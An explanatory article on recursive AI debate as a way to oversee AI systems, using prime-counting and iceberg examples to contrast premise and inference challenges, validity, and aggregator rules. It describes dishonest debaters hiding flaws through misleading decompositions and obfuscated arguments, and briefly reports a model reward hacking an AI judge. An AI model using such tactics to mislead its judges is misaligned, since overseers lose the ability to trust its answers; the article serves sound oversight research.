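# Disputing the inference or disputing a premise in recursive AI debate

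## How a recursive debate narrows to one disputed point

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue about a question, a judge decides which won, and the developer uses the verdict to train both. In a recursive debate, one system defends a claim by splitting it into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to settle directly.

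### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to supervise tasks that are hard for people to judge. When a person can do a task, such as labelling an image, a system can learn it by imitation. Even when a person cannot do the task, such as steering an oddly built robot through a backflip, a system can still be trained if the person can recognise a good result. On harder tasks this fails too, because the flaws in the result are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out a flaw, but the person may be unable to tell whether it is real, and would then need someone to criticise the criticism. In a debate, two systems answer each other's objections until they reach a point the person can decide.

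*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later post on the theory of debate, illustrates what is at stake with the example of Robert Moses. He never held elected office in New York, but he drafted state laws, and a few phrases in them gave him enormous power that the legislators who passed them had not noticed. If an AI system drafted laws, expert lawyers would have to read every line in each training example to rule out the same trick, but a rival drafter of equal skill could point them to the phrase.

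In the simplest form of the game, both systems see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they regarded whether this holds in any given setting as an empirical question. If it does, a system trained to win will learn to be honest, since a lie gives its opponent a way to win. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

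The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. All the points and counterpoints that bear on the question form a huge tree, and the debate follows one path through it, leaving out the beaches, the weather in February and the case for Hawaii. OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), described debaters who narrow a disagreement to "simpler and simpler factual disputes" until a person can judge one directly. The paper compares this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot rate a champion's opening move but can watch two champions play the game out and count the score.

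Experimental support was slight at first. Irving and colleagues ran one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, in which the debaters saw the whole image and the judge, a small trained classifier, saw six pixels. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters had each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels. But the debaters could not misreport a pixel, and neither had to argue from one statement to another, so the result is weak evidence about debates in words. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers have since trained language models by debate on mathematics problems with known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), they first trained a single model on an AI judge's scores. The scores kept rising while the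 model's real accuracy peaked and then fell. Training by debate could mitigate this problem.

### From free text to explicit recursion

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates over short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one, before a judge who knew less physics than either. The team eventually wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

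In the early debates, the two sides alternated free-text messages of up to 350 characters. These debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or answer it with another question. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The opponent asked what varying density meant and then demanded an explanation of something else. Judges struggled to track which objections had been answered. Dishonest debaters often took control of what the team called the "narrative flow", and in many debates each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point.

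In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Barnes said she didn't think a more careful reader would have seen through this. When two physicists argue about a problem and each alleges a mistake by the other, they can tell which alleged mistake to look into, but a listener who doesn't understand the problem can't. So the debaters, not the judge, have to choose where the debate goes next, and the rules have to keep both of them there.

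In explicit recursion, the debaters set out their arguments as separate claims and choose one to contest, and the next round covers only that claim. The judge decides the whole debate on the last round, which should by then concern something very narrow. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) presents this structure as a remedy for evasiveness. The structure stopped debaters from escaping a weak point by changing the subject, but it had its own problems, some of which appeared only after the debates had a fixed form.

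### The parts of a recursive debate

One debater, the *proponent*, defends a claim, and the other, the *challenger*, chooses what to dispute. (Papers on the subject mostly call them Alice and Bob.) The proponent supports the claim, called the *parent claim*, with several *subclaims*. A parent claim and its subclaims together form a *decomposition*. When the challenger disputes a subclaim, that subclaim becomes the parent claim of the next round, and the proponent has to decompose it.

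All the decompositions a challenger could demand form a tree with the original claim at the top. A *leaf* is a point where the splitting stops and the judge rules directly. The rules also set a *depth limit*, a maximum number of rounds, because otherwise a struggling proponent could keep splitting claims forever. The *judge* represents human judgment but does not have to be a person every time. Human rulings are slow and expensive, so a model that has learned to predict them can make most of the decisions during training.

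### A debate about prime numbers

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, and there are eight up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. In a variant of the debate small enough to follow in full, the proponent claims there are seven, and the depth limit allows two rounds of splitting.

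In the first round, the proponent offers two subclaims, that there are 3 primes up to 10 and that there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. The second is true, but the challenger disputes the first because there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). The proponent defends the disputed subclaim by splitting it into 2 primes up to 5 and 1 prime from 6 to 10. The second is again true, since 7 is the only prime in that range, and the challenger disputes the first. The debate has now reached its depth limit, so the judge counts the primes up to 5, finds three (2, 3 and 5) instead of two, and rules for the challenger.

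| Range | Proponent's count | True count | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 7 | 8 | The proponent split it |
| Up to 10 | 3 | 4 | The challenger disputed it; the proponent split it |
| 11 to 20 | 4 | 4 | Nobody examined it |
| Up to 5 | 2 | 3 | The challenger disputed it; the judge ruled it false |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 1 | Nobody examined it |

The judge checked only one statement, about the first five whole numbers. The debaters never discussed whether 17 is prime, and the proponent never had to write out the part of the tree below "4 primes from 11 to 20". At the end, the judge knew only that the proponent could not defend a total of seven, not that the right total is eight.

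The challenger could win this way because each false count split into parts that included another false count. The two ranges in each round cover every number in the parent's range exactly once, and the proponent's counts add up (3 + 4 = 7 and 2 + 1 = 3), so if the total is wrong, at least one of the parts must be wrong too. The proponent's original total was one prime short, and so was the last disputed count. Putting the error in the other half, by claiming 4 primes up to 10 and 3 from 11 to 20, would not have helped, because the challenger would have disputed that half instead. The challenger did need to know which count was false. Disputing "4 primes from 11 to 20" in the first round would have lost the debate, since a proponent can defend a true count truthfully in every later round. For the same reason, the challenger could not have beaten a proponent who claimed eight primes and split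 the claim correctly.

### What one path can show about the whole tree

The judge could have done the whole count unaided with only twenty numbers, but the debate saves work when the range is larger. In Irving and colleagues' version, the proponent counts the primes in a very large range, and the challenger keeps choosing a half to dispute until only one number is left. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests that one number. A range of about a million numbers takes twenty halvings.

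In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) still have one debater split claims and the other pick among the subclaims. They calculate that if every claim has *q* subclaims and the debate runs to depth *d*, exploring the full tree takes time on the order of *q* to the power *d*. With ten subclaims per claim and a depth of six, the tree has a million leaves, but a single debate passes through only six decompositions and ends at one leaf.

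Prime counting also illustrates a theorem in the 2018 paper. The theorem replaces the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and gives the debaters unlimited computation. If both debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Without the debaters, the same judge can settle only questions in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect any practical learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. It gave them hope that the judge's weakness need not be what limits the system.

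A single transcript does not prove the debated claim. If the challenger follows one path down to a leaf and the judge finds the leaf true, the judge still has not seen the rest of the tree. The judge's only reason to trust the rest is that a capable challenger who wanted to win would have gone to a false subclaim if there had been one. As Barnes told Filan, a transcript convinces only a reader who assumes that all the unchallenged answers were correct. The judge cannot check that assumption by reading more closely, because it depends on the challenger's skill and motive.

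Outside arithmetic the narrowing is less regular, but it can work in much the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which one AI system submits a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library does not behave as the first system claims. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can quickly look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

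In both rounds of the prime debate, the challenger only had to find a false subclaim and attack it. Suppose instead that the proponent had claimed that there are seven primes up to 20 and supported this with two true subclaims. What could the challenger have disputed then?

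## A false subclaim and a step that does not follow

A proponent can support a false count with true subclaims by leaving out a number. Suppose the proponent claims that there are 7 primes up to 20 because there are 4 up to 10 and 3 from 12 to 20. Both subclaims are true, since the primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7, and those from 12 to 20 are 13, 17 and 19. The addition is also correct. But the true total is 8, because 11 is also prime and falls in neither range.

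Suppose the rules allow only a *premise challenge*, in which the challenger denies one of the subclaims. If the challenger disputes the 4 primes up to 10, the proponent splits them into 3 primes up to 5 and 1 prime from 6 to 10. If the challenger disputes the 3 primes from 12 to 20, the proponent splits them into 1 prime from 12 to 15 and 2 primes from 16 to 20. All four smaller counts are correct, so the judge checks whichever one the debate reaches and rules for the proponent. The challenger loses even if it knows that the answer is 8 and which number is missing.

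In an *inference challenge*, the challenger argues that the parent claim would not follow even if the subclaims were true. A challenger who spots the faulty inference here names 11. The judge sees that 11 is a prime below 20 and that neither range includes it, and rules for the challenger without recounting anything.

Leaving out one number is a mild abuse of premise-only rules. The proponent could also inflate the count by making the ranges overlap. There are 4 primes up to 10 and 5 from 7 to 20, which add up to 9 because 7 is counted twice. The subclaims need not even be related to the parent claim. A proponent could defend any falsehood, for example that a faulty program has no bugs, with the single subclaim that 2 is a prime number. The challenger could dispute only that subclaim, and a judge who ruled only on the last round would have to rule for the proponent, since 2 is prime.

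In the physics debates at OpenAI, Barnes and colleagues found that the dishonest debater often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest debater had to pick one claim to pursue, but none was false. Barnes and Christiano call this problem "misleading implications" and list it among those they met after introducing recursion.

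One of the physics arguments concerned an iceberg floating in a tub with a large air bubble inside it. The argument was that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "its displacement" means the volume of water that the ice alone pushes aside, that volume does increase. But the tub overflows only if the ice and the air together push aside more water than before, and the argument leaves out the air, much as the prime count leaves out 11.

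### Validity and soundness

Logicians have standard terms for the two ways an argument can go wrong. Subclaims *entail* a parent claim when they cannot all be true while the parent claim is false. A decomposition is *valid* if its subclaims entail the parent claim, and *invalid* otherwise. Validity is a property of the *inference step*, the move from the subclaims together to the parent claim, and does not depend on whether the subclaims are true. A decomposition is *sound* if it is valid and all its subclaims are true.

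The parent claim of a sound decomposition must be true, so nobody can give a sound decomposition of a false claim. Whatever the proponent offers in support of a false claim will contain a false subclaim, an invalid step or both. All three cases can arise with the false claim that there are 7 primes up to 20:

| Subclaims offered | Are they all true? | Is the step valid? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primes up to 10; 4 from 11 to 20 | No, there are 4 up to 10 | Yes |
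| 4 primes up to 10; 3 from 12 to 20 | Yes | No, it leaves out 11 |
| 4 primes up to 10; 3 from 14 to 20 | No, there are 2 from 14 to 20 | No, it leaves out 11, 12 and 13 |

Barnes and Christiano apply much the same two tests to the argument trees from their physics debates. A tree has a flaw if one of its nodes does not follow from that node's children, or if one of the dishonest debater's answers is obviously worse than the honest one.

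There could never have been 3 primes up to 10, so if "cannot" in the definition of entailment is taken literally, that false count entails every claim, because it can never be true while something else is false. The judge can avoid this by treating the counts as unknown and holding fixed only what needs no argument, such as how the ranges fit together and how to add. If there were 3 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20, there would have to be 7 up to 20, so that step is valid. If there were 4 up to 10 and 3 from 12 to 20, the total could be 7 or 8, depending on whether 11 is prime, so the judge can see that this step is invalid without knowing whether it is.

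In the theory of debate, "sound" can also describe a protocol (the rules of a debate) rather than an argument. Li and colleagues call a protocol sound if the challenger can defeat a false claim however the proponent plays, and *complete* if the proponent can defend a true claim however the challenger plays. A protocol can be sound in this sense only if its rules let the challenger expose both kinds of unsound argument.

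### Two readings of the conditional

Every decomposition has an *associated conditional*, which says that if all the subclaims are true, the parent claim is true. An inference challenge denies this conditional, but people can mean different things by "if". Let *A* stand for the subclaims taken together and *F* for a false parent claim.

In elementary logic, "if *A* then *F*" usually means only "it is not the case that *A* is true and *F* is false". This *material conditional* is true whenever *A* is false, even if *A* and *F* are unrelated. The conditional "if there are 3 primes from 14 to 20, then there are 7 primes up to 20" is true on this reading because there are only 2 primes from 14 to 20.

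An inference challenge can also deny that *A* entails *F*. The table compares the two readings for a false parent claim.

| *A* | *F* | "Not both *A* true and *F* false" | "*A* entails *F*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | False |
| False | False | True | True or false, depending on the step |

On the material reading, if *F* is false, then exactly one of *A* and "if *A* then *F*" is false, because the conditional is false when *A* is true and true when *A* is false. Barnes and Christiano use this in a formal example. A debater who has to defend a false claim *F* picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both *A* and "if *A* then *F*". An opponent who cannot tell whether *A* is true cannot tell which of the two is false. Repeating this at every level of the tree produces an obfuscated argument, in which neither debater can feasibly find the flaw.

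The judge is in the same position as that opponent. When *F* is false, ruling on the material conditional amounts to ruling on *A*. But *A* may be a set of large claims, each with its own tree that the debate was supposed to spare the judge from exploring, so an inference challenge of this kind would not narrow the dispute.

On the entailment reading, *A* can be false and the step also invalid, as with the 4 primes up to 10 and the supposed 3 from 14 to 20. The judge can reject that step by looking at the ranges, without counting the primes from 14 to 20. The judge only has to ask whether the subclaims, if true, would guarantee the parent claim.

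A debate therefore needs the entailment reading, or something close to it. The material reading is difficult for the judge, and it would also let the proponent win by refuting one of their own subclaims, which is absurd. Suppose the challenger points out that the ranges leave out 11, 12 and 13. The proponent could reply that there are really only 2 primes from 14 to 20, so the subclaims are not all true and the material conditional holds.

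The entailment reading also helps a challenger who can see a gap but does not know which subclaims are true. An example from Barnes and Christiano illustrates this, though they use it to make a different point. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody is known to have factored, has no prime factors. Mathematicians can show that it has some without finding them. The debater picks a number X and argues that there is no prime factor less than X and no prime factor greater than X. At least one of these subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Read strictly, the subclaims also leave out X itself. A challenger who disputed the step would lose on the material reading, because the subclaims are not both true, but could win on the entailment reading by pointing to X. The advantage is small, since a more careful proponent would say "X or less", and the challenger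 would again have to guess which subclaim was false.

### Why a false claim must lose

These definitions are enough to argue that a false claim loses under the right rules. Suppose the debate runs as in the first prime example, with a fixed number of rounds, except that the challenger may dispute the step instead of a subclaim. If the challenger does, the judge rules on the step and the debate ends. Having the judge rule immediately is a simplification, because a difficult step may need its own argument.

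The honest challenger follows a simple rule: dispute a false subclaim if there is one, and otherwise dispute the step.

The argument is by induction on the height of the tree, which is the number of rounds of splitting that remain. It shows that the challenger beats a false claim when no rounds remain, and that this still holds each time a round is added.

1. At height 0, the claim is a leaf. It is false, so the judge rules for the challenger.
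2. Take a false claim at height *h*, where *h* is at least 1, and assume that the challenger can beat any false claim at height *h* − 1.
3. If every subclaim were true and the step were valid, the claim would be true. It is false, so a subclaim is false or the step is invalid.
4. If a subclaim is false, the challenger disputes it. The debate continues with a false claim at height *h* − 1, which the challenger can beat.
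5. If no subclaim is false, the step must be invalid. The challenger disputes it, and the judge rules for the challenger.

The proponent does not have to fix the tree in advance, but waiting to see what the challenger disputes before inventing the next decomposition would not help, because the argument covers every decomposition the proponent could offer.

The order in which the challenger checks the subclaims and the step matters only on the material reading. On that reading, a false subclaim makes the conditional true, so a challenger who disputed the step while a subclaim was false would lose. On the entailment reading, a challenger faced with a false subclaim and an invalid step can attack either, so it would be just as safe to check the step first and look for a false subclaim only if the step was valid. That may well be easier, since the challenger can often examine the step without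 investigating any of the subclaims.

By a similar argument, an honest proponent can win whatever the challenger disputes, provided that the proponent's claim is true and that in every round the proponent can offer true subclaims in a valid step, ending in leaves that the judge can recognise as true. If the challenger disputes a subclaim, the proponent defends another true claim with one round fewer. If the challenger disputes the step, the judge finds it valid and the proponent wins. If the debate reaches a leaf, the judge finds it true and the proponent wins.

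If an honest proponent supports a true claim with true subclaims that do not establish it, the challenger can win by pointing to the gap. The argument also does not help a proponent who is right but cannot find a suitable tree of subclaims within the depth limit.

Li and colleagues prove a version of this guarantee in which the honest proponent's work grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. In each round, the proponent has to find one decomposition and answer its questions.

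### Where the proof breaks without an inference challenge

The third line of the induction concludes that a subclaim is false or the step is invalid. If the rules allow only premise challenges, the challenger can use only the first half of that conclusion. The proof would then need a stronger line, that a false claim always has a false subclaim. That fails in the missing-number example, where the claim of 7 primes is false but both its subclaims are true. The challenger has no false claim to carry into the next round, so the induction cannot continue.

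Li and colleagues can and do use the stronger line, even though their challenger can't dispute the inference, because their rules check the inference in another way. The debaters agree beforehand on an *aggregator*, an algorithm that computes the answer to a question from the answers to its subquestions. The simplest aggregator returns yes for the parent question if every subquestion's answer is yes. In each round, the proponent answers every subquestion and loses at once if the aggregator's result differs from the proponent's answer to the parent question.

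Suppose the proponent's answer to the parent question is wrong but passes this consistency check. If all the proponent's answers to the subquestions were right, the aggregator would have returned the right answer, and the proponent's wrong answer would have failed the check. So at least one of the subanswers is wrong, and the challenger can dispute it.

This reasoning depends on how Li and colleagues define an aggregator. It may accept a decomposition only if right answers to the subquestions yield the right answer to the parent question. In the missing-number example, the subquestions are whether there are 4 primes up to 10 and whether there are 3 from 12 to 20, and the right answer to both is yes. The simple aggregator would then wrongly conclude that there are 7 primes up to 20. A proper aggregator therefore has to reject the decomposition, and under their rules a debater who proposes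 a rejected decomposition loses immediately. They also require that people can easily verify that the aggregator accepts only correct decompositions, and they let it reject some correct ones that are hard to verify.

So the protocol still needs a reliable test of the inference step. Li and colleagues build this test into the rules. With an inference challenge, the judge tests the step instead, and only when a challenger asks for it.

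For some tasks, such a test takes almost no work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe debates about whether a long computation ran correctly. The natural way to split the claim that a stretch of the computation is correct is into one claim about each half. The two halves contain every step, so if both are correct, the whole stretch is. If the rules always put the cut at the midpoint, the proponent cannot skip a step. An argument about an iceberg, or about whether a research project used a suitable statistical method, has no midpoint, so the proponent has to choose the parts.

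### The four conditions

The induction is short because it assumes a workable standard for when a conclusion follows, words with fixed meanings, a challenger who can find the flaw, and a judge who rules correctly on any challenge.

Even in the prime debate, the debaters need to know what the judge will take as given when deciding whether a step follows. Suppose a proponent claims, correctly, that there are 8 primes up to 20, because there are 4 up to 10, 11 is prime, and there are 3 from 13 to 20. The subclaims are all true, but they leave out 12. A strict judge would call the step invalid, while a more relaxed judge would accept it because everyone knows 12 is even. Either policy can work if the debaters know it in advance, since under the strict one an honest proponent can add that 12 is not prime. Setting a standard is harder outside mathematics, where most good evidence supports a conclusion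 without guaranteeing it, and a judge who insisted on entailment would reject many honest arguments.

The third line of the proof uses the subclaims as premises of a step, and the fourth treats one of them as a claim to debate, so each subclaim must mean the same thing in both lines. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, made up of 3 up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the second count is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If it includes 5, the second count is true, but the step of adding the two counts fails because 5 is counted twice. The challenger can win under either meaning, so the dishonest debater can escape only by including 5 when defending the count and excluding it when defending the step.

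The proof also assumes that every claim is either true or false. Barnes and Christiano mention the philosophers' example "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king. They changed their rules so that debaters argue about which of two answers is better. The induction can still work if, whenever the proponent's answer is the worse one, either at least one supporting answer is worse than its rival or the supporting answers fail to show that the proponent's answer is better.

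The proof establishes that a flaw exists, but the challenger can follow its rule only if it knows where the flaw is. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating the subproblems did. In the earlier prime debate, the false count lay in one of four possible final ranges, so a challenger who picked a subclaim at random in each round would have had a one in four chance of finding it. Each further round of two-way splitting halves that chance. A challenger who is certain that the claim is false can therefore still lose if the argument is large and its single error is well hidden.

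An invalid step is sometimes easier to find than a false subclaim, because the challenger can see the whole step at once. But the challenger still has to examine the right step. If the proponent's first decomposition is valid and the invalid step comes three rounds later, one of the first subclaims is false, and the challenger has to choose that subclaim before seeing the invalid step.

In the proof, the judge has to recognise false leaves and invalid steps. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated what this requires in a comment on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. Factored cognition is the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into smaller ones. In its strong version, a person has to find the breakdown. Shah argued that debate needs only a weak version, because the debaters find it. The weak version requires that every question have a tree of smaller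 questions in which a person can verify the answer at each leaf, and can verify every other answer assuming the answers below it are correct.

Shah then added in brackets that the person "never verifies an incorrect answer given correct subanswers". This addition protects against a missing number. Without it, a judge who approved every step would meet the requirement. Such a judge would always side with honest proponents, but would also side with a proponent who left out 11.

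It is odd to ask a judge who may doubt the subanswers to assume that they are correct. The essay raises a related worry about debate as a whole, that the judge must accept claims about huge computations until someone disproves them. Its author would rather have the judge assess each claim on its merits. This worry has less force for a single inference challenge, because the judge only supposes the subclaims are true for one ruling and need not believe them. But a judge who lets doubts about a subclaim influence the ruling may reject a valid step, and one who already agrees with the conclusion may overlook a gap. How often human and AI judges make these mistakes is an empirical question that the proof cannot settle.

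## Rules that let a challenger dispute the inference

The rules of a debate can turn an inference step into a claim that the challenger may dispute like any other, give the challenger a separate kind of objection to the step, or leave the testing to a procedure that everyone agreed on beforehand. The missing-number argument, which concludes that there are 7 primes up to 20 because there are 4 up to 10 and 3 from 12 to 20, is a good test case for all three.

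### The step as one more subclaim

The simplest rule is that every list of subclaims must end with the associated conditional. The proponent would then have to offer three statements:

1. There are 4 primes up to 10.
2. There are 3 primes from 12 to 20.
3. If statements 1 and 2 are true, there are 7 primes up to 20.

The challenger may dispute any of the three statements. The proponent then either supports the disputed statement with a new list, which also ends with a conditional, or stops and asks the judge to rule on it. The judge decides only whether that statement is true. If the judge can't tell, the challenger wins, so an honest proponent keeps splitting disputed statements until the judge can easily confirm the one in question.

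Here the challenger disputes statement 3. To support it, the proponent has to state a claim that the first list left out, something like "every prime up to 20 lies in one of the two ranges". The omission has therefore become an ordinary false subclaim one round later, and the challenger disputes it by naming 11.

This rule also shortens the proof that a false claim must lose. Without the rule, the proof has to cover both false subclaims and invalid steps. With the conditional on the list, a false claim always has at least one false statement under it, so the challenger needs no special move to dispute the inference. As explained earlier, the conditional still has to mean that the subclaims entail the parent claim.

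One argument for treating the conditional like any other statement is that facts and inferences are hard to separate. "There are infinitely many primes" sounds like a plain fact, but a mathematician defends it by deriving it from more basic assumptions, so a debate about it would be entirely about inferences. A proponent can also shift difficulty between the subclaims and the inference. To support the true claim that there are 8 primes up to 20, the proponent could list eight subclaims: 2 is prime, 3 is prime, and so on up to 19. Each is easy to check, but most of the difficulty is then in the inference, which assumes that no other number up to 20 is prime. Or the proponent could offer the single subclaim that there are 8 primes from 2 to 20, which makes the inference trivial but is as hard to check as the original claim.

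The proponent must not be allowed to word the conditional. Suppose statement 3 said that if there are 4 primes up to 10 and 3 from *11* to 20, there are 7 up to 20. That conditional is true, since the two ranges cover every number up to 20 and 4 + 3 = 7. All three statements would then be true, the parent claim would still be false, and the challenger would have nothing to dispute. The rules can prevent this by generating the conditional automatically from the subclaims as written.

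The list always leaves out one small step, from "1 and 2 are true" and "if they are true, there are 7 primes" to "there are 7 primes". This step has the same form in every round, so people need to check it only once. A challenger who demanded another conditional to justify it could keep demanding more forever.

### Objecting to the structure of an argument

OpenAI's 2019 rules gave the challenger a separate objection for a bad inference. Barnes and colleagues also made the two sides symmetrical, so that each debater is the proponent of one position and the challenger of the other. A round goes as follows:

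1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each states a position and supports it with 2 to 4 claims, all within 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, as many as fit into another 250 characters. An objection can concern a particular claim or the overall structure of the argument.
3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection to their own argument. An objection that a debater concedes becomes part of that debater's argument.
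4. If any contested objections remain, the next round is about one of them. One debater defends the claim and the other defends the objection, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

When the debate reaches its depth limit or nobody contests an objection any longer, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached. The judge receives the text of every round but should focus on the last one, using the earlier ones only to interpret its claims.

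In the missing-number case, the honest debater objects to the structure of the argument by pointing out that 11 is prime and lies in neither range. If the dishonest debater contests this, the next round is about a statement that the honest debater can support with two easily checked claims. If the dishonest debater concedes it, they admit that their argument for 7 missed a prime. Their only other option is to steer the debate elsewhere, for example by disputing the honest debater's claim that there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. The rules did not specify who picks the objection for the next round, so the team cautiously let the dishonest debater pick. This helps the dishonest debater little, because the honest debater's count is true and they can defend it in the extra round.

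The symmetry was a response to dishonest debaters who said true things within a misleading breakdown of the problem. Barnes and colleagues found that debates seemed to go worse when the honest debater could only attack such an argument than when the honest debater built a case. The new rules therefore had each side build one argument and attack another. Seeing both arguments can also help the judge spot a missing number. A judge who sees "up to 10, and 11 to 20" next to "up to 10, and 12 to 20" may notice that the second leaves out 11 before anyone objects.

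The team was less happy with the rule for debates that ended early because a debater had conceded every objection. The judge had to assume that they would more likely than not have accepted any of those objections after a debate, and that no other claim was open to an obvious objection. Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, however weak it is. The honest debater should then contest it only if that offers better odds than conceding. What the judge can infer from a concession therefore depends on how the debaters decide when to concede, which in turn depends on what they expect the judge to infer.

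The character limits helped the judge but left debaters little room to be precise. A debater could use a vague phrase in a 250-character statement and explain it differently later, so the rules also included cross-examination.

### The meta-debate question

A dishonest debater could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. If the honest debater took one of those claims into the next round, the rest of the debate would be about something that was not in dispute. Barnes and Christiano addressed this problem in their 2020 rules, under which the debaters compared two answers to a question.

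To address this, they added one more question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" They called debate about this question *meta-debate*. If the dishonest debater's claims do not support the dishonest answer, the honest debater makes this question the subject of the next round and explains why the claims are misleading. In the iceberg example, the honest debater could accept the claim about the ice and use the meta-debate to point out that it omits the air.

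Like the conditional on the proponent's list, the meta-debate question lets a debater dispute the inference. Its wording is the same in every round, so the proponent can't misword it. But the question requires a comparison, which changes what each side has to show.

In the missing-number case, the question is whether 7 or 8 is the better total, given 4 primes up to 10 and 3 from 12 to 20. Pointing out that nobody has mentioned 11 would defeat a claim that these counts entail a total of 7. It is not quite enough here, because the gap leaves both 7 and 8 possible. The challenger also has to establish that 11 is prime, which is easy here but might not be in other cases.

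An honest proponent who skips something obvious fares better under the comparison. A strict judge of entailment would reject an argument for the correct total of 8 if its subclaims left out 12. Under the meta-debate question, the challenger would need a better answer than 8, and pointing out that 12 is missing does not provide one.

A proponent might try to rescue a bad step by withdrawing one of the subanswers it depends on. Barnes and Christiano introduced a rule to deal with probabilities that could also prevent this. Both debaters had to answer each question assuming that the earlier answers of whoever wrote the question were right. If the same rule applies to the meta-debate question, the proponent has to defend the step with the subanswers as given.

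The judge's final task closely resembles the meta-debate question. Barnes told Filan that the judge in the later format sees a question and each debater's main answer, subquestions and supporting answers, then picks the better main answer. So when a debate stops, the judge must consider how well the supporting answers in the last round back up the main one. The judge does not do this for earlier rounds unless a debater has taken the debate there.

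Neither post reports how often judges gave the right verdict with and without the meta-debate question. A problem in real debates prompted the question, but the argument that the question solves this problem is theoretical.

### A rule for combining answers

In the theory papers of 2025 and 2026, an aggregator tests every inference without waiting for a challenge. Li and colleagues define a *one-step aggregator* as an algorithm with three inputs: a question *x*, a list of subquestions *y* and a list of proposed answers *z*. It first accepts or rejects the decomposition (*x* and *y*), and this decision must not depend on *z*. If it accepts, it returns an answer to *x*, which must be correct whenever all the answers in *z* are correct.

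Li and colleagues use only yes-or-no questions, but an example about primes is easier to follow with numerical answers. The question could be how many primes there are up to 20, and the subquestions could be how many there are in smaller ranges. A suitable aggregator accepts a decomposition only if the ranges cover every number up to 20 exactly once, and then adds up the counts.

A proponent who splits the question into "up to 10" and "12 to 20" loses immediately, because the aggregator rejects those ranges. The challenger and the judge do nothing, and nobody has to notice that 11 is prime. If the proponent uses "11 to 20" instead, the true counts are 4 and 4, which the aggregator adds up to 8. The consistency check requires the aggregator's total to match the proponent's answer, so a proponent who has claimed 7 can pass only by giving a false count, which the challenger can dispute.

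The aggregator's role in Li and colleagues' soundness proof comes down to one line. Let *a* be the proponent's wrong answer to a question whose right answer is *g*, and let *z* be subanswers that have passed the check. If all of them were right, then

*a* = *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *g*,

where *M* is the aggregator. This contradicts the assumption that *a* is wrong. The first equals sign comes from the consistency check. The second comes from the definition of the aggregator, and it is the only place in this argument where the validity of the inference matters.

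Li and colleagues' definition requires more than entailment. Suppose the claim is that there are 8 primes up to 20, and the subclaims are that there are 5 up to 10 and 3 from 11 to 20. The step is valid, since 5 and 3 make 8, but both subclaims are false and the parent claim is true. With yes-or-no questions, an aggregator that returns yes only when every subanswer is yes would receive the correct answer, no, to both subquestions and wrongly return no. The definition therefore doesn't allow it to accept this decomposition. Asking for the counts themselves avoids the problem, because the correct counts always add up to the correct total.

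Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a similar fixed procedure in their 2025 work on prover-estimator debate. When the proponent names subquestions there, it claims that the procedure would answer the parent question correctly if given correct answers to them. The 2026 definition adds an explicit power to reject a decomposition for which that claim might be false.

People still have to judge inferences in this design, but they do it before the debate, when they verify the aggregator. For prime counts, they have to understand why adding the counts for separate ranges that cover everything gives the right total. Verification is harder in one of Li and colleagues' examples, where a claim about a statistical method counts as true if most of the relevant published papers support it. Someone has to accept that rule as a test of the claim. If journals seldom publish studies that found problems with the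 method, most papers could support a false claim, and a debater who knew this could not object to the rule during the debate. The same mistake would affect every debate that used the rule.

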